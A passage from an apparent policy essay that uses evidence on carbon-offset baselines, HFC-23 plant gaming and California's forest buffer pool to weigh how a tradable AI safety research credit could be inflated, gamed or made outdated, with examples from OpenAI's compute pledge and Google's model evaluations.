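where *D* is the share of real losses that the map detects and *F* is the share of intact forest that it marks as lost. In the wet tropics, Mitchard and colleagues put *D* at 0.83 and *F* at 0.002, so a measured saving of 50 hectares would be a true saving of about 60. In the dry forests of southern and eastern Africa, they put *D* at 0.19 and *F* at 0.08, and the same 50 hectares would mean about 455. That would bring the invented project's credits much closer to being justified.

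Poor maps could therefore explain much of the apparent inflation of baselines in dry woodland, but little of it in rainforest. Even in dry woodland, they don't explain every high baseline. *The REDD controversy*, by the rating company Calyx Global, multiplies one project's historical loss of 7 hectares by five to correct for the map. That gives 35 hectares, but the project's baseline rises to 547, more than 15 times as much.

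Mitchard and colleagues found two calculation errors in West's paper. West's team had compared its results with the 89 million credits predicted for the projects, which had received only 65 million. It had also used the wrong figures to convert hectares into tonnes. Correcting both errors raises the share of sound credits from 6.1% to 9.8%.

Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, tested Verra's claim about local drivers. To explain the gap, a hidden local threat would need to make forest loss more likely and also make people more likely to set up a project there. The strongest factor that researchers already measure, a forest's remoteness, doesn't fit this pattern, because projects tend to be in remote places, where fewer people clear land.

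Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues had data on the claims of 23 projects, which had claimed 3.9 times as much avoided forest loss as the team's estimates supported. Five had claimed less than the estimates supported. The team then tested the effect of a hidden factor as strong as remoteness that worked in Verra's favour. Such a factor would justify the claims of 10 projects, one twice as strong would justify 15, and one three times as strong would justify 17. Nobody has identified a factor that powerful, but a project owner with good local evidence could still be right about a particular forest. The test also left out projects without much moist forest, so it can't settle the argument about dry woodland.

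Swinfield and colleagues, whose six evaluations show far too many credits overall, also worked out where the excess came from at 17 projects with published reference areas. These areas could be much easier to reach than the projects. In one Peruvian case, an average spot in the reference area was 13.8 hours' travel from a town with healthcare, against 25.5 hours for the project. To find out how much each choice mattered, the team started from its own estimate and replaced one ingredient at a time with the project's:

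| Version of the estimate | Forest loss avoided, % a year (median) |
|---|---|
| Independent estimate with matched controls | 0.18 |
| Using the project's own figure for loss inside its borders | 0.20 |
| Also using the project's reference area instead of matched controls | 0.64 |
| Also adjusting the reference area to the project's own forest maps | 0.35 |
| The figure the project claimed | 0.95 |

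The reference area raised the estimate a lot, and the projects' own maps lowered it again. The largest increase, from 0.35 to 0.95, is the remainder, which is attributed to the owners' forecasts of future loss. With only 17 projects, most of these steps are not statistically significant individually, so the exact split is uncertain.

On the whole, the journalists were right that Verra had issued far too many credits, but wrong to suggest that most projects did nothing. Swinfield and colleagues found reduced forest loss at 36 of 44 projects. Julia Jones, who worked on that study, said in the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* that "'bad credits' do not necessarily mean 'bad projects'". A project owner needs to do good work to deserve credits, but a buyer who uses those credits to cancel its own emissions also needs the number of credits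 to be right.

### When the average is right and the credits are wrong

One option is to bar project owners from choosing their own baseline. California's forest programme tried something close to this. For projects that improve how owners manage their forests, it often sets the baseline at the regional average carbon per hectare for that type of forest.

Suppose a region has ten forests of equal size. Five hold 130 tonnes per hectare because their owners log lightly, and five hold 70. The average, which the programme uses as its baseline, is 100. The five owners with 130 tonnes can join the programme, change nothing, and earn credits for 30 tonnes per hectare. The other five would have to let their trees grow for years before they earned anything, so they stay out. The average is correct, but none of the credits represent additional carbon storage, because owners can choose whether to join.

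Some American studies suggest that owners enrolled forests that already compared well with the average. According to Probst and colleagues, Stapp's team found that the 90 projects it studied were on land that had been logged less than the regional average for decades before joining. Coffield and colleagues compared 16 Californian projects with similar forests and found no significant evidence that the projects stored more carbon or logged less after they started. Badgley and colleagues examined 72 projects and attributed over-crediting to owners joining because their forests were already above the average. Newer REDD+ rules set baselines for whole regions, so owners no longer choose the reference area, but Swinfield and colleagues warn that regions may still join when they expect their forest loss to fall.

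Projects that regrow forests need a different kind of baseline, an estimate of how many trees would have come back unaided. Australia gives credits to landholders who help native forest return, for example by keeping livestock away. In dry country, trees also come back after a few wet years, so a landholder could earn credits for regrowth caused by rain. In 2026, the Australian Conservation Foundation's *‘Invisible forests’: study reveals carbon credit scam* announced new research on these credits and called for a ban on coal and gas companies using offsets to comply with the country's climate laws. The foundation is a campaign group, and "scam" implies an intent to deceive, though a baseline can be faulty without one. A comparison with similar neighbouring land that gets the same rain would show how much of any regrowth the landholders had caused.

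### A lab that was growing anyway

An AI safety credit would need a baseline too. The simplest is the previous year's amount, as in the proposed AI security tax credit.

Suppose an outside lab did 50 units of safety research last year. It has since won several grants and planned 80 units for this year. If its credits are counted from last year's level, it earns 30 credits for work that was going to happen anyway. If the AI developer with a duty of 100 units does 60 itself, buys these 30 credits, and finds 10 sound credits elsewhere, its duty brings about only 70 units of research.

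The credit money might have some effect, of course. Say the lab does 85 units instead of 80. It then earns 35 credits, of which 5 are for new work, or 14%. In general, if the lab did *B* units last year, would have grown by a fraction *g* in any case, and does *e* extra units because of the credits, then

share of credits that are real = *e* / (*gB* + *e*)

With *B* at 50 and *e* at 5, planned growth makes an enormous difference:

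| Planned growth | Credits issued | New research | Share of credits that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10% | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 60% | 35 | 5 | 14% |
| 100% | 55 | 5 | 9% |
| 200% | 105 | 5 | 5% |

The credits lead to the same amount of research in every row. A baseline from last year works quite well for a university department whose budget barely changes, but it is close to useless for an AI lab that doubles in size every year.

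An old baseline gives forest owners too many credits when forest loss is falling, as it was in Brazil, because they earn credits for staying below the baseline. Research labs earn credits for rising above it, so an old baseline gives them too many when research is growing. Fixing the baseline for ten years, as REDD+ projects did, would make this error much worse. If a lab had always planned to double its research every year from 50 units, a baseline fixed at 50 would give it 50 credits in the first year, 150 in the second and 350 in the third, all for planned work.

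As with a research tax credit, this baseline also excludes labs that shrink. If a lab would have fallen from 50 units to 20 but credit money kept it at 45, it would earn nothing for the 25 units saved. Such a lab would have little reason to apply, so applicants would tend to be labs that are growing.

The programme could try to forecast growth, but it would then have the same trouble as Verra with its methodologies. Suppose that the lab did 20 units three years ago, then 30, then 50, and does its planned 80 this year:

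| Rule for setting the baseline | Baseline | Credits for the same 80 units |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the past three years | 33 | 47 |
| Last year's amount | 50 | 30 |
| Straight-line trend | 63 | 17 |
| Constant growth rate | 79 | 1 |

Each of these rules sounds reasonable, and a seller who could choose among them would pick the average. The constant growth rate works here because the lab's plans continue its past growth. If its hiring boom had been about to end and it had planned only 55 units, this rule would still predict 79. Credit money could then fund 20 extra units, and the lab would earn no credits for them.

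Using an industry average instead would repeat California's problem. Suppose AI companies use an average of 5% of their computing power for safety research, company A already uses 8%, and company B uses 2%. Company A could sell its surplus of 3 percentage points to company B. Both would then count as meeting the 5% standard, but together they would do only as much safety research as before.

### What outsiders can learn about a lab's plans

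The right baseline for the outside lab is the 80 units in its own plan, but a lab's plan for next year is usually private, and the lab can rewrite it. If credits counted from a budget that the lab handed in, a lab planning 80 units could earn more credits by reporting 55. Documents that the lab needs for other purposes are harder to manipulate. A lab can't easily tell a funder that a grant will pay for 80 units and tell the crediting programme that it had planned only 55.

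Outsiders don't know big AI companies' plans, and they also lack a reliable starting figure. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its computing power to a safety team is among the most specific public commitments, but the company didn't say how many chips this was. Outsiders could not work out how much the team should have received, let alone whether it received it.

A baseline that counts safety staff can be distorted when a company reorganises. When OpenAI disbanded its team for aligning superintelligent AI in 2024, a count of that team's members would have dropped to zero, even if some of them continued similar work in other departments. If OpenAI had later set up a new team and used zero as the baseline, every researcher transferred to it would have counted as an addition.

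A usable baseline would need several years of figures on staff time, spending and computing power, all using the same definition of safety research. A company that starts keeping these records because credits are on offer gets to decide how to classify its earlier work. If it labels past borderline projects "capabilities" and future ones "safety", its reported safety research will grow even if its researchers do the same work as before.

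### Too few labs for a control group

Comparing sellers with labs that don't sell credits would avoid relying on anyone's plans, but there may be too few labs to compare.

When West's team tested whether a project's saving was more than luck, it used a placebo test. Researchers pretend that an area without a project had one, run the whole calculation on it, and repeat this for many such areas. If a real project's saving is larger than almost all of the pretend ones, it is probably not a fluke. With one seller and *N* comparison labs, the best possible result is that the seller shows the largest effect of all, and this would happen by pure chance with a probability of

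1 / (*N* + 1)

With five comparable companies, that chance is 1 in 6, or about 17%. Researchers usually want 5% or less, which takes at least 19 comparison companies, and far fewer than that train the most advanced models. West's team could draw a thousand circles on a map of Peru to find comparison areas, but researchers can't add AI companies that way. Mitchard and colleagues objected that even the few areas chosen from those thousand circles were a poor match.

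AI companies also affect one another much more than distant forests do. If a lab uses money from selling credits to hire five researchers from a comparison lab, it has five more and the comparison lab has five fewer, so the gap between them grows by ten. A programme that relied on the comparison would credit the seller with ten extra researchers, although it hired only five and the field as a whole gained none.

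Comparison is more promising for the smaller outside labs that would sell most of the credits. There may be enough university groups and non-profits to compare 50 that sell credits with 150 that don't, especially if their funders report grants in a common format. Even then, the estimate would be much more reliable for the group than for any one lab. Swinfield and colleagues had thousands of plots to compare and up to five evaluations of the same project, but they found a statistically significant saving at only 12 of 42 projects.

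A programme could therefore measure the average effect across all its sellers and reduce everyone's credits to match. If the comparison showed that a quarter of the sellers' growth was due to the credits, a lab that grew by 40 units would get 10 credits. Swinfield and colleagues suggest something similar for forests, where a buyer can spread its purchases over many projects or count fewer credits than it bought. But a lab whose 40 units all depended on credit money would also get only 10 credits, which might not cover the cost of the research, while a lab that had planned its 40 units anyway would be happy with 10.

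## Preventing sellers from creating the problem they are paid to fix

A forest owner who inflates a baseline does so on paper, without cutting down more trees. But some chemical plants that sold credits for destroying a waste gas could raise their baseline by making more of the gas.

### A waste gas worth more than the product

The gas, HFC-23, is an unavoidable byproduct of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for plastics such as Teflon. The CDM counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a plant that burned a tonne instead of releasing it earned 11,700 credits.

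Burning it is cheap. Carbon Market Watch's *Ethically Bankrupt*, which the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency wrote in 2010, puts the cost at €0.17 per credit. From its prices we can work out what a plant earned for each tonne of HFC-23, if it made about 35 tonnes of refrigerant in the process:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sales of the refrigerant | €56,400 |
| Raw materials for the refrigerant | −€35,600 |
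| 11,700 credits at €8 each | €93,600 |
| Destroying the gas | −€2,000 |

The World Bank, which had contracted to buy almost 130 million credits from two Chinese plants, replied to critics that credits did not bring in more than the refrigerant. This could be true in China, where the government took 65% of the credit revenue and left the plant about €32,800. But after paying for raw materials, the plant kept only about €20,800 from the refrigerant, so it still earned more from the credits. The Indian company Gujarat Fluorochemicals reported that credits made up 88% of its revenue in 2007.

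By late 2010, 19 of these plants had received 52% of all the credits the CDM had issued, according to the *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)* from the UNFCCC, the UN climate body.

### Two caps, and plants that ran right up to them

Refrigerant plant operators can change how much waste gas they make. UNFCCC's *Note on AM0001* puts the amount at 1.4% to 4.0% of refrigerant output, depending on how the plant runs. Schneider and colleagues warned the CDM early on that credits had a large effect on the cost of making the refrigerant. According to UNFCCC, governments also recognised that crediting new plants could raise world production of both the refrigerant and the waste gas.

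The CDM added safeguards. Only plants that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004 could take part. A plant could earn credits on no more refrigerant than it had made in its highest-output year of that period. The waste ratio used to calculate its credits was capped at 3%, or at the plant's lowest annual ratio from that period if that was lower.

The caps stopped plants from earning more credits by producing more waste than in the past, but plants still lost a lot of money if they reduced their waste. Suppose a plant made 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant in its best year and its lowest ratio of HFC-23 to refrigerant was 2.9%. It can earn credits on at most 290 tonnes of HFC-23, or about 3.4 million credits a year. If it improves its process and lowers the ratio to 1.1%, it has only 110 tonnes to destroy and loses 2.1 million credits a year, worth about €17 million at €8 each.

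CDM Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a campaign group's request to change the rules, used 163 of the plants' own monitoring reports. Before the credits, plants' ratios had ranged from 1.64% to 5.44%. Under the credits, 11 of the 17 plants that had received them ran steadily at or just above the ratio at which their credits were capped. One Chinese plant, capped at 2.88%, had told the CDM that it would probably destroy extra gas without credit because its past ratios were all higher than the cap. It then ran at 2.90% in 2007 and 2.89% in each of the next three years.

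The most direct evidence comes from plants that had used up their credits for the year. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. At the Changshu Haike plant, HFC-23 averaged 1.1% of refrigerant output over five such months, and about twice that when credits were available, though the plant made a normal amount of refrigerant in the months without credits. This method compares a plant with itself, whereas forest studies have to find a similar forest elsewhere. However, only two plants had a full reporting period without credits.

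Refrigerant output also tracked the crediting rules. One plant made 15 to 20 tonnes a day until it reached the cap on output eligible for credits, then cut back or shut down until its next crediting year began on 1 May. The UN panel responsible for the methodology counted 12 plants that stopped at the cap, six that went above it and two that stayed below.

Some of this could be innocent. The panel noted that a plant might schedule its yearly maintenance for after it reached the cap. The CDM announced the HFC-23 scheme in 2003, and the panel found that 14 of 19 plants had their highest output in 2004, the last year that counted towards the cap. Plants might have raised output to get a higher cap, but demand for refrigerant was also growing fast. The panel concluded that the allegations were correct for some plants but not all, and recommended changing the methodology. It also noted that the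 rules did not stop an operator from measuring the gas several times and reporting the reading it preferred.

### What Russian plants did without the caps

Joint Implementation, the other Kyoto scheme, provided something close to an experiment. Two Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 and SF6 had used the CDM's safeguards but dropped them in June 2011, with effect from January 2010. A third project, which destroyed SF6, never had any.

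Schneider and Kollmuss examined the records of all three projects, which covered four production facilities. Kollmuss and colleagues report that waste at the two projects rose abruptly to record levels from the second quarter of 2011 and stayed high. Most of the increase came from making more waste per tonne of product, whereas higher demand for refrigerant would have raised output.

SF6 is a gas used in electrical equipment, and some of it ends up in a factory's waste stream. At the HaloPolymer plant in Perm, waste rose about eightfold, from 2% of useful output before crediting to 16.9% between 2008 and 2010, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. That increase is a fairer measure of the effect of credits than a comparison with the 0.2% default in UN guidelines, which would give a factor of about 85. The default is meant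 for countries where most buyers don't need very pure gas, and the plant was already at ten times that level before crediting.

Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that the four facilities received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66–79% of those issued while no safeguards applied. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) gives their total as 54 million, so more than half of the credits they sold were excess.

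Some of the waste may have existed only in the records. According to Kollmuss and colleagues, Russia's national inventory listed SF6 emissions of 28 to 53 tonnes a year before the projects, but operators claimed the projects prevented 93 to 199 tonnes a year. The third project won approval only in 2011 or 2012, and its operator claimed credits back to 2008. Kollmuss and colleagues conclude that operators made more waste to earn credits, which fits the abrupt rise in 2011. For the earlier years, an operator who could choose which figures to report would have had the same motive to report high ones.

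The plants burned the extra HFC-23, so the gas itself did little harm, but each extra tonne did harm by generating credits whose buyers could emit another 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

### Whether the strict rules made up for the gaming

These projects also did a lot of good. An incinerator costs about $13.6 million and earns money only from credits. Kollmuss and colleagues therefore rate such projects as very likely additional, which fits the 68% ratio that Probst and colleagues found for HFC-23.

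Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, go further and argue that the CDM plants may have caused no net harm at all. The caps stayed fixed while demand grew. If a plant would have made 350 tonnes of HFC-23 without the CDM, had a cap of 290 and destroyed everything, the last 60 tonnes were a real reduction that nobody could sell. They compared such uncredited reductions with the excess credits at 12 plants, 11 of them in China, from 2006 to 2013. Converted to millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide, the change in world emissions was:

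| Assumption about gaming | Low waste without the CDM | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +66 | −76 | −555 |
| Plants influenced their baseline years | +118 | 0 | −503 |
| Two plants also ran only for the credits | +147 | +40 | −430 |

Munnings and colleagues consider the zero the most likely result. The low column assumes that plants would have gradually installed incinerators without credits, which is doubtful because Munnings and colleagues know of no plant in a developing country that did so outside the CDM. But the middle column depends on one expert's suggestion that waste would have grown by 4.6% a year until 2008 and then levelled off.

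Another problem is that the uncredited reductions depend on the assumption that plants would have made more refrigerant than their caps allowed for. If 12 plants stopped at the cap, other factories probably supplied the extra refrigerant, and the ones outside the CDM released their waste gas, which would have cancelled part of the saving. Some of the saving was real, though. A study that Munnings and colleagues cite estimated from the monitoring reports that plants had destroyed 20% more HFC-23 than they received credits for. Newer estimates also put the warming effect of HFC-23 at 14,800 times that of carbon dioxide, so each tonne destroyed prevented about a quarter more warming than its credits showed.

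The caps probably kept the CDM's losses modest, since the worst over-crediting happened in Russia after plants dropped the caps. The claim that the losses were exactly zero is much less well supported.

### How regulators responded

According to CDM Watch (2011), the CDM's Executive Board suspended the methodology in 2010 after the UN panel confirmed the loopholes. In 2011 the Board approved a revised version that capped the waste ratio at 1%, which cut the credits by two-thirds for a plant with a 3% ratio. UNFCCC's *Approaches for AM0001* describes a less strict option the Board had considered, a ratio of about 1.2% for plants that also burned the gas from their uncredited production lines.

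The new cap did not apply to crediting periods that had already begun. According to a campaign group's press release, *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue* (PR Newswire), the Board renewed a South Korean project under the old rules at the same meeting, and the project could earn 4.3 million credits as a result.

Buyers' governments acted more decisively. The EU barred companies in its cap-and-trade system from using HFC-23 credits after April 2013, and New Zealand did the same from December 2012. CDM Watch's *HFC-23 update* (2011) reports that 15 EU countries joined Denmark in June 2011 in extending the ban to parts of the economy outside that system. The two Russian projects dropped their safeguards that same month.

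The bans stopped the bad credits but also removed the income that had paid to run the incinerators. In January 2016, Munnings and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether plants would keep destroying HFC-23 once their crediting periods ended. If they all stopped, they would release the equivalent of about 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. China had let companies use HFC-23 credits in its own pilot markets and was considering subsidies, but only for plants already in the CDM.

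An alternative to a ban was to pay plants the extra cost of destroying the gas plus a reasonable return, instead of the market value of the credits. *The Curious Case of HFC-23*, by the US environmental group NRDC, proposes this approach.

### When making harm pays

Paying only the extra cost would work because gaming depends on the gap between the price of a credit and the seller's costs. Take one extra unit of harm. Let *p* be the income from the credits for removing it, *m* the cost of making it, and *r* the cost of removing it. The seller's profit from making and then removing it is *p* − *m* − *r*, so gaming pays when

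*p* > *m* + *r*

The seller must also be able to choose how much harm there is, and the programme must give credits for the extra unit.

A refrigerant plant could make an extra tonne of HFC-23 in two ways. It could run its process less efficiently, which would cost about €3,600 if the wasted materials were worth about a tonne of refrigerant (*m* is about €1,600 and *r* is €2,000). Or it could make 35 more tonnes of refrigerant that nobody wants, for about €37,600 in materials and destruction. At €8 a credit, a Chinese plant kept €32,800 from the extra tonne's credits after tax, so it would gain a lot from the first method and lose money on the second. An untaxed plant would keep €93,600 and gain from both. This rough calculation leaves out wages and energy, but it fits the panel's view that plants were probably not making refrigerant just for its waste.

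China's tax and the 1% ratio both narrow the gap. CDM Watch had asked for a ratio of 0.2%, and calculated that running an existing incinerator would still be profitable at $1 a credit.

*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Calel 2011), a comment on Schneider's article, argues that better formulas won't be enough, because sellers know the regulator will issue credits rather than accept higher emissions. Suppose a developer could build a factory that emits 100 tonnes, or 10 with a filter, on land that would otherwise emit 5. Once the factory is built, the regulator has to choose between 100 tonnes and 10, so it issues 90 credits to get the filter installed, even if it foresaw all of this. The developer expects this and builds the factory. Emissions rise from 5 to 10, and the developer has 90 credits to sell.

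The CDM did hold out in one important case, refusing credits to new refrigerant plants for years. As Calel's argument predicts, the drawback was that nobody paid new plants to burn their waste. A regulator can make a credible threat if it is willing to let some harm happen.

### Paying for each flaw fixed

We have to reason from the carbon case here. An AI safety programme might issue a credit for every flaw a company fixes in its model, such as a type of question that gets the model to give dangerous instructions. This looks attractive because flaws are much easier to count than reductions in risk.

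Suppose a company skips some safety training, which saves it $500 and creates a flaw. Because creating the flaw saves money, *m* is negative. Fixing the flaw later costs $2,000, and the credit sells for $10,000, so the company makes $8,500 per flaw. If it sells 40 of these credits to the hypothetical developer with a duty of 100 units, that duty still brings about only 60 units.

Sellers' commercial motive to avoid everyday errors gives some protection against their creating problems they are then paid to fix. This protection is weakest for harms that fall mostly on other people, which is also where Calel expects bad carbon projects.

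A before-and-after test on the same model can't rule out that the seller created the flaw if the seller trained the "before" model. The programme would have to supply the starting model itself, or pick one that someone else had already released. An outside lab that repairs another company's model can't create the model's flaws, although it could count one flaw as ten or agree with the company to share the proceeds.

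The CDM's caps would work badly for AI. A cap based on the last model's flaws would give a company a reason to leave just as many in the next one, as the Chinese plant did with its 2.88%. Excluding new sources worked for refrigerant because old plants ran for many years. AI companies replace their models so often that a programme covering only models released before it was announced would soon have nothing left to credit.

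### Holding finished work back

A lab can also game the credits without making anything worse, by delaying safety work until it can sell it. Take the invented lab that did 50 units last year and plans 80 this year and in each of the next two years. The programme counts credits from the previous year's amount. If the lab saves 20 units of finished work for the second year, it does the same research in total but earns more:

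| Year | Units if nothing is held back | Credits | Units if 20 are held back | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| 2 | 80 | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| 3 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Total | 240 | 30 | 240 | 50 |

A lab that games the credits by delaying a paper loses only the benefit of publishing sooner. That loss may be small if few people are waiting for the paper, and large if a rival lab might publish first. Meanwhile, everyone else waits a year for the safety work.

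The trick works because the lab loses no credits when its output falls from 100 units to 80. If the programme took back 20 credits in the third year, the lab would end up with 30 credits with or without the trick. But the lab could avoid losing them by leaving the programme after the second year, so the programme would have to hold back some credits until later years had passed.

Sellers may also try to delay rules that would make their work compulsory, because legally required work is no longer additional. China and India opposed tightening the HFC-23 methodology, according to Inside Climate News' *China, India Opposed To Closing $5 Billion Loophole in Kyoto Treaty*. It quotes Samuel LaBudde of the Environmental Investigation Agency saying that both countries were also willing to hold up direct regulation of such gases under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer,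 to keep their projects. LaBudde was campaigning against those projects, and governments can have other reasons to resist a treaty change. But an AI company that sells credits for a safeguard would have the same motive to oppose a law requiring every company to use it.

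## Making sure the result lasts, is not displaced and is counted once

A forest owner can set a fair baseline, do everything the credits pay for, and still sell credits that turn out to be worthless. A fire may burn the trees a few years later, the loggers who would have cut them may move to another forest, or somebody else may already have counted the same tonne of carbon dioxide.

### How a buffer pool works

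Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels affects the climate for hundreds to thousands of years. California's forest programme treats carbon in trees as permanent if it stays there for 100 years after the project last earns credits. A project can earn credits for 25 years, so its owner has to monitor the forest for at least 125 years, according to the California Air Resources Board (2020), the regulator that runs the programme.

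An owner who cuts too many trees or leaves early has to replace the lost credits. If a wildfire or disease kills the trees, the regulator cancels one credit from the buffer pool for every tonne lost. Projects contribute a share of their credits to this pool when they earn them, so a project that earns 100,000 credits and has to contribute 15% can sell 85,000.

Badgley and colleagues (2022), in *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized*, worked out what the pool's credits were meant to cover. By January 2022, 148 projects had contributed 31.0 million:

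| Risk | Share of its credits that a project contributes | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Wildfire | 2–4% | 19% |
| Disease and insects | 3% | 18% |
| Wind, ice, floods and other natural disasters | 3% | 18% |
| Bankruptcy, overcutting and other financial or management risks | 1–9% | 44% |

To see what these percentages imply, suppose a forest loses a share *x* of its carbon to fire every year and none of it grows back. Then

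share lost in 100 years = 1 − (1 − *x*)^100

A 4% contribution covers a loss of about 0.04% a year over a century, which is equivalent to a fire killing every tree once in 2,500 years. If fires took 0.2% a year, the forest would lose about 18% of its carbon in a century. Badgley and colleagues know of no published analysis that justifies California's percentages. The rules assign the same fire risk to a forest in upstate New York as to one in the dry West, and they make no allowance for fires becoming more common as the climate warms.

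### What fires have done to California's pool

By the end of 2021, large wildfires had burned six projects. The regulator had already cancelled 1.1 million credits for two of them. For the other four, Badgley and colleagues combined the projects' own carbon records with satellite-based estimates of how many trees the fires had killed. Where those estimates were missing, they used data from similar fires nearby. They estimated total losses across all six projects at 5.7 to 6.8 million credits, or 95–114% of all the credits that projects had contributed to cover a century of fires.

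The estimate is probably too low. For three of the fires, the team calculated a loss of 4.3 to 5.5 million tonnes, while the Climate Trust, a non-profit that works on carbon projects, calculated 6.8 million.

The regulator can use any credit in the pool to cover any loss, so using up the wildfire share doesn't empty the pool. But the other shares may be too small as well. Twenty projects hold 14.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in tanoaks, which are very vulnerable to sudden oak death. In three scenarios from Badgley and colleagues, losses from this disease alone would equal 82%, 110% or 159% of the credits set aside for all diseases and insects. These losses have not happened yet, and the scenarios assume that the disease kills half or more of the affected trees.

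A record number of the programme's forests burned in 2024 (Badgley 2024, *Increasingly active wildfire seasons threaten the sustainability of forest-backed carbon offset programs*). *California's forest offset program has a reporting problem* (Badgley 2025) estimates that wildfire had consumed almost 40% of the pool, about twice the share meant to cover wildfire. In July 2026, a fire burned more than half of a project in central Oregon and will probably remove over 500,000 credits from the pool, about 2% of what was left (Badgley 2026, *The 2026 fire season has officially begun for California forest offset projects*). Badgley expected losses from a second burning project to be at least as large.

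The official balance overstates the size of the pool. In 2025 the regulator reported 28.3 million credits, but this did not subtract losses from the Lionshead fire, which burned a project in Oregon in 2020. Subtracting them would shrink the pool by roughly 10%. The rules give owners 23 months to submit a verified estimate of the carbon that survives a fire, yet after 60 months no figure had been published. The regulator and the registry had said that the project reported the fire properly and that technical reasons had delayed publication.

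Owners can also bring the same risk back into the programme by re-enrolling burned land. CarbonPlan (2024), the non-profit where Badgley works, describes a burned project that left the programme with a net loss to the pool of 0.93 million credits, then tried to enrol again. If it succeeds, its owner can earn new credits on the same land.

The regulator wrote in July 2020 that its rules were conservative and still reflected the best available science. The Lionshead fire broke out within two months. The rules date from 2015, and a state law now requires the regulator to report to lawmakers on offsets by 31 December 2026, according to Mason's *Offset Updates for Climate Center webinar* (2026).

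A pool can work if the contributions match the risk. In 2026, a team led by Chao Wu estimated that natural risks are about four to eight times larger than California's rules assume, as a team member explains in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *An empirical approach to quantifying forest carbon risks* (2026). Projects now contribute 8–10% of their credits for natural risks, so if the estimate is right, they would need to contribute between a third and four-fifths. Few owners would join at the upper end of that range. It would be cheaper to use the team's maps to credit forests in places that are unlikely to burn. The University of Utah's *Carbon markets underestimate risks U.S. forests face from climate change* reports that broad areas of Idaho, Arizona, New Mexico and Southern California have at least an 80% chance of losing carbon to wildfire in the next century.

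There is a similar dispute over Verra's buffer pool. *New research finds that Verra's buffer pool for REDD projects is way too small*, on the campaign blog reddmonitor, reports that a study of tropical forests found that projects contribute too little to the pool in almost every scenario, in some cases by a factor of more than 11. Verra replied that it bases contributions on a scientific risk assessment and that it had used few of the pool's 76 million credits. But a low number of claims in the early years is weak evidence that the pool is large enough to last for decades. Nature4Climate's *Buffer Pools Beyond* (2026), which supports credits for protecting nature, also concludes that buffer pools need additional safeguards.

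A buffer pool also covers only carbon that physically escapes. *Embracing imperfection* (2025) points out that if a programme discovers it miscalculated a credit, no pool replaces that credit, even though the buyer's claim is just as wrong as after a fire. The pool's own credits can also be miscalculated. Under California's regional baselines, many landowners received credits despite changing little, and some of those credits are now in the pool as insurance.

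### How long a safety finding stays useful

A published safety finding can't be lost to fire like the carbon stored in a forest, and it will always be true of the model the researchers tested. But a company needs to know whether it also holds for the model it is about to release.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape the character of Claude, the company's model, often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is evidence about one company's models in different situations, but if training doesn't reliably carry over from one situation to another, we shouldn't assume that a method will work on the next model until someone has tried it.

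Companies have an incentive to assume that safety evaluations still apply after they update a model. In February 2026, Google updated Gemini Deep Think, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes asking Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that the earlier model's evaluations still applied, and later added that Google had also run further tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested to Gallagher that Deep Think had already been running on a new model.

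The comparison with carbon is weaker when it comes to how long results last. A tonne of coal emissions lasts for centuries, so the credit that offsets it has to last as well. A developer that buys 40 units of research instead of doing them skips work that would also have become outdated, so the purchased research only needs to stay useful for as long as the skipped work would have.

Research bought from an outside lab could lose its value faster than a developer's in-house research. Suppose in-house research keeps 80% of its value with each new generation of models, because the developer works on its newest system. Outside research keeps only 50%, because the lab could study only older public models. After two generations, 40 units of in-house research would be worth 25.6 and 40 purchased units would be worth 10. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured real ones. The difference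 could also go the other way, because a general method for finding hidden goals may outlast a fix that a developer made for one product.

A buffer pool would not help much. Insurance works best when losses happen at different times, but one change in how companies train their models could make hundreds of findings outdated at once, much as a drought year can lead to fires in many forests. The credits in the pool would also represent old findings, so they would lose value at the same time.

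Credits with an expiry date would be a better solution. Researchers have proposed something similar for forests, where a buyer would in effect rent carbon storage and have to buy again when the term ended. A safety credit could count for one year, and the lab could renew it by showing that its method still worked on current models. Repeating a test usually costs less than developing it. But the lab would need access to those models, and the developer that controls them might not want to grant it, because a failed test would mean its credits had expired.

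### OpenAI's promise of 20%

Safety work can also disappear because a company changes its mind. In July 2023, OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, over four years, but it disbanded the team in 2024. Several people familiar with the team's work told Fortune in May 2024 that the team had never come close to receiving this share and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. In August 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company.

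This is a different promise, although Altman presented it as the same one. The compute no longer had to go to research on superintelligent AI, so tests of current products could count towards the 20%. The amount of compute also changed. Suppose a company had 100 chips in 2023 and its number of chips doubles every year. If it sets aside 20 of the original chips for all four years, safety work gets 80 of the 1,500 chip-years available, or about 5%. If it sets aside 20% of its chips each year, safety work gets 300 chip-years. Outsiders still can't check either version.

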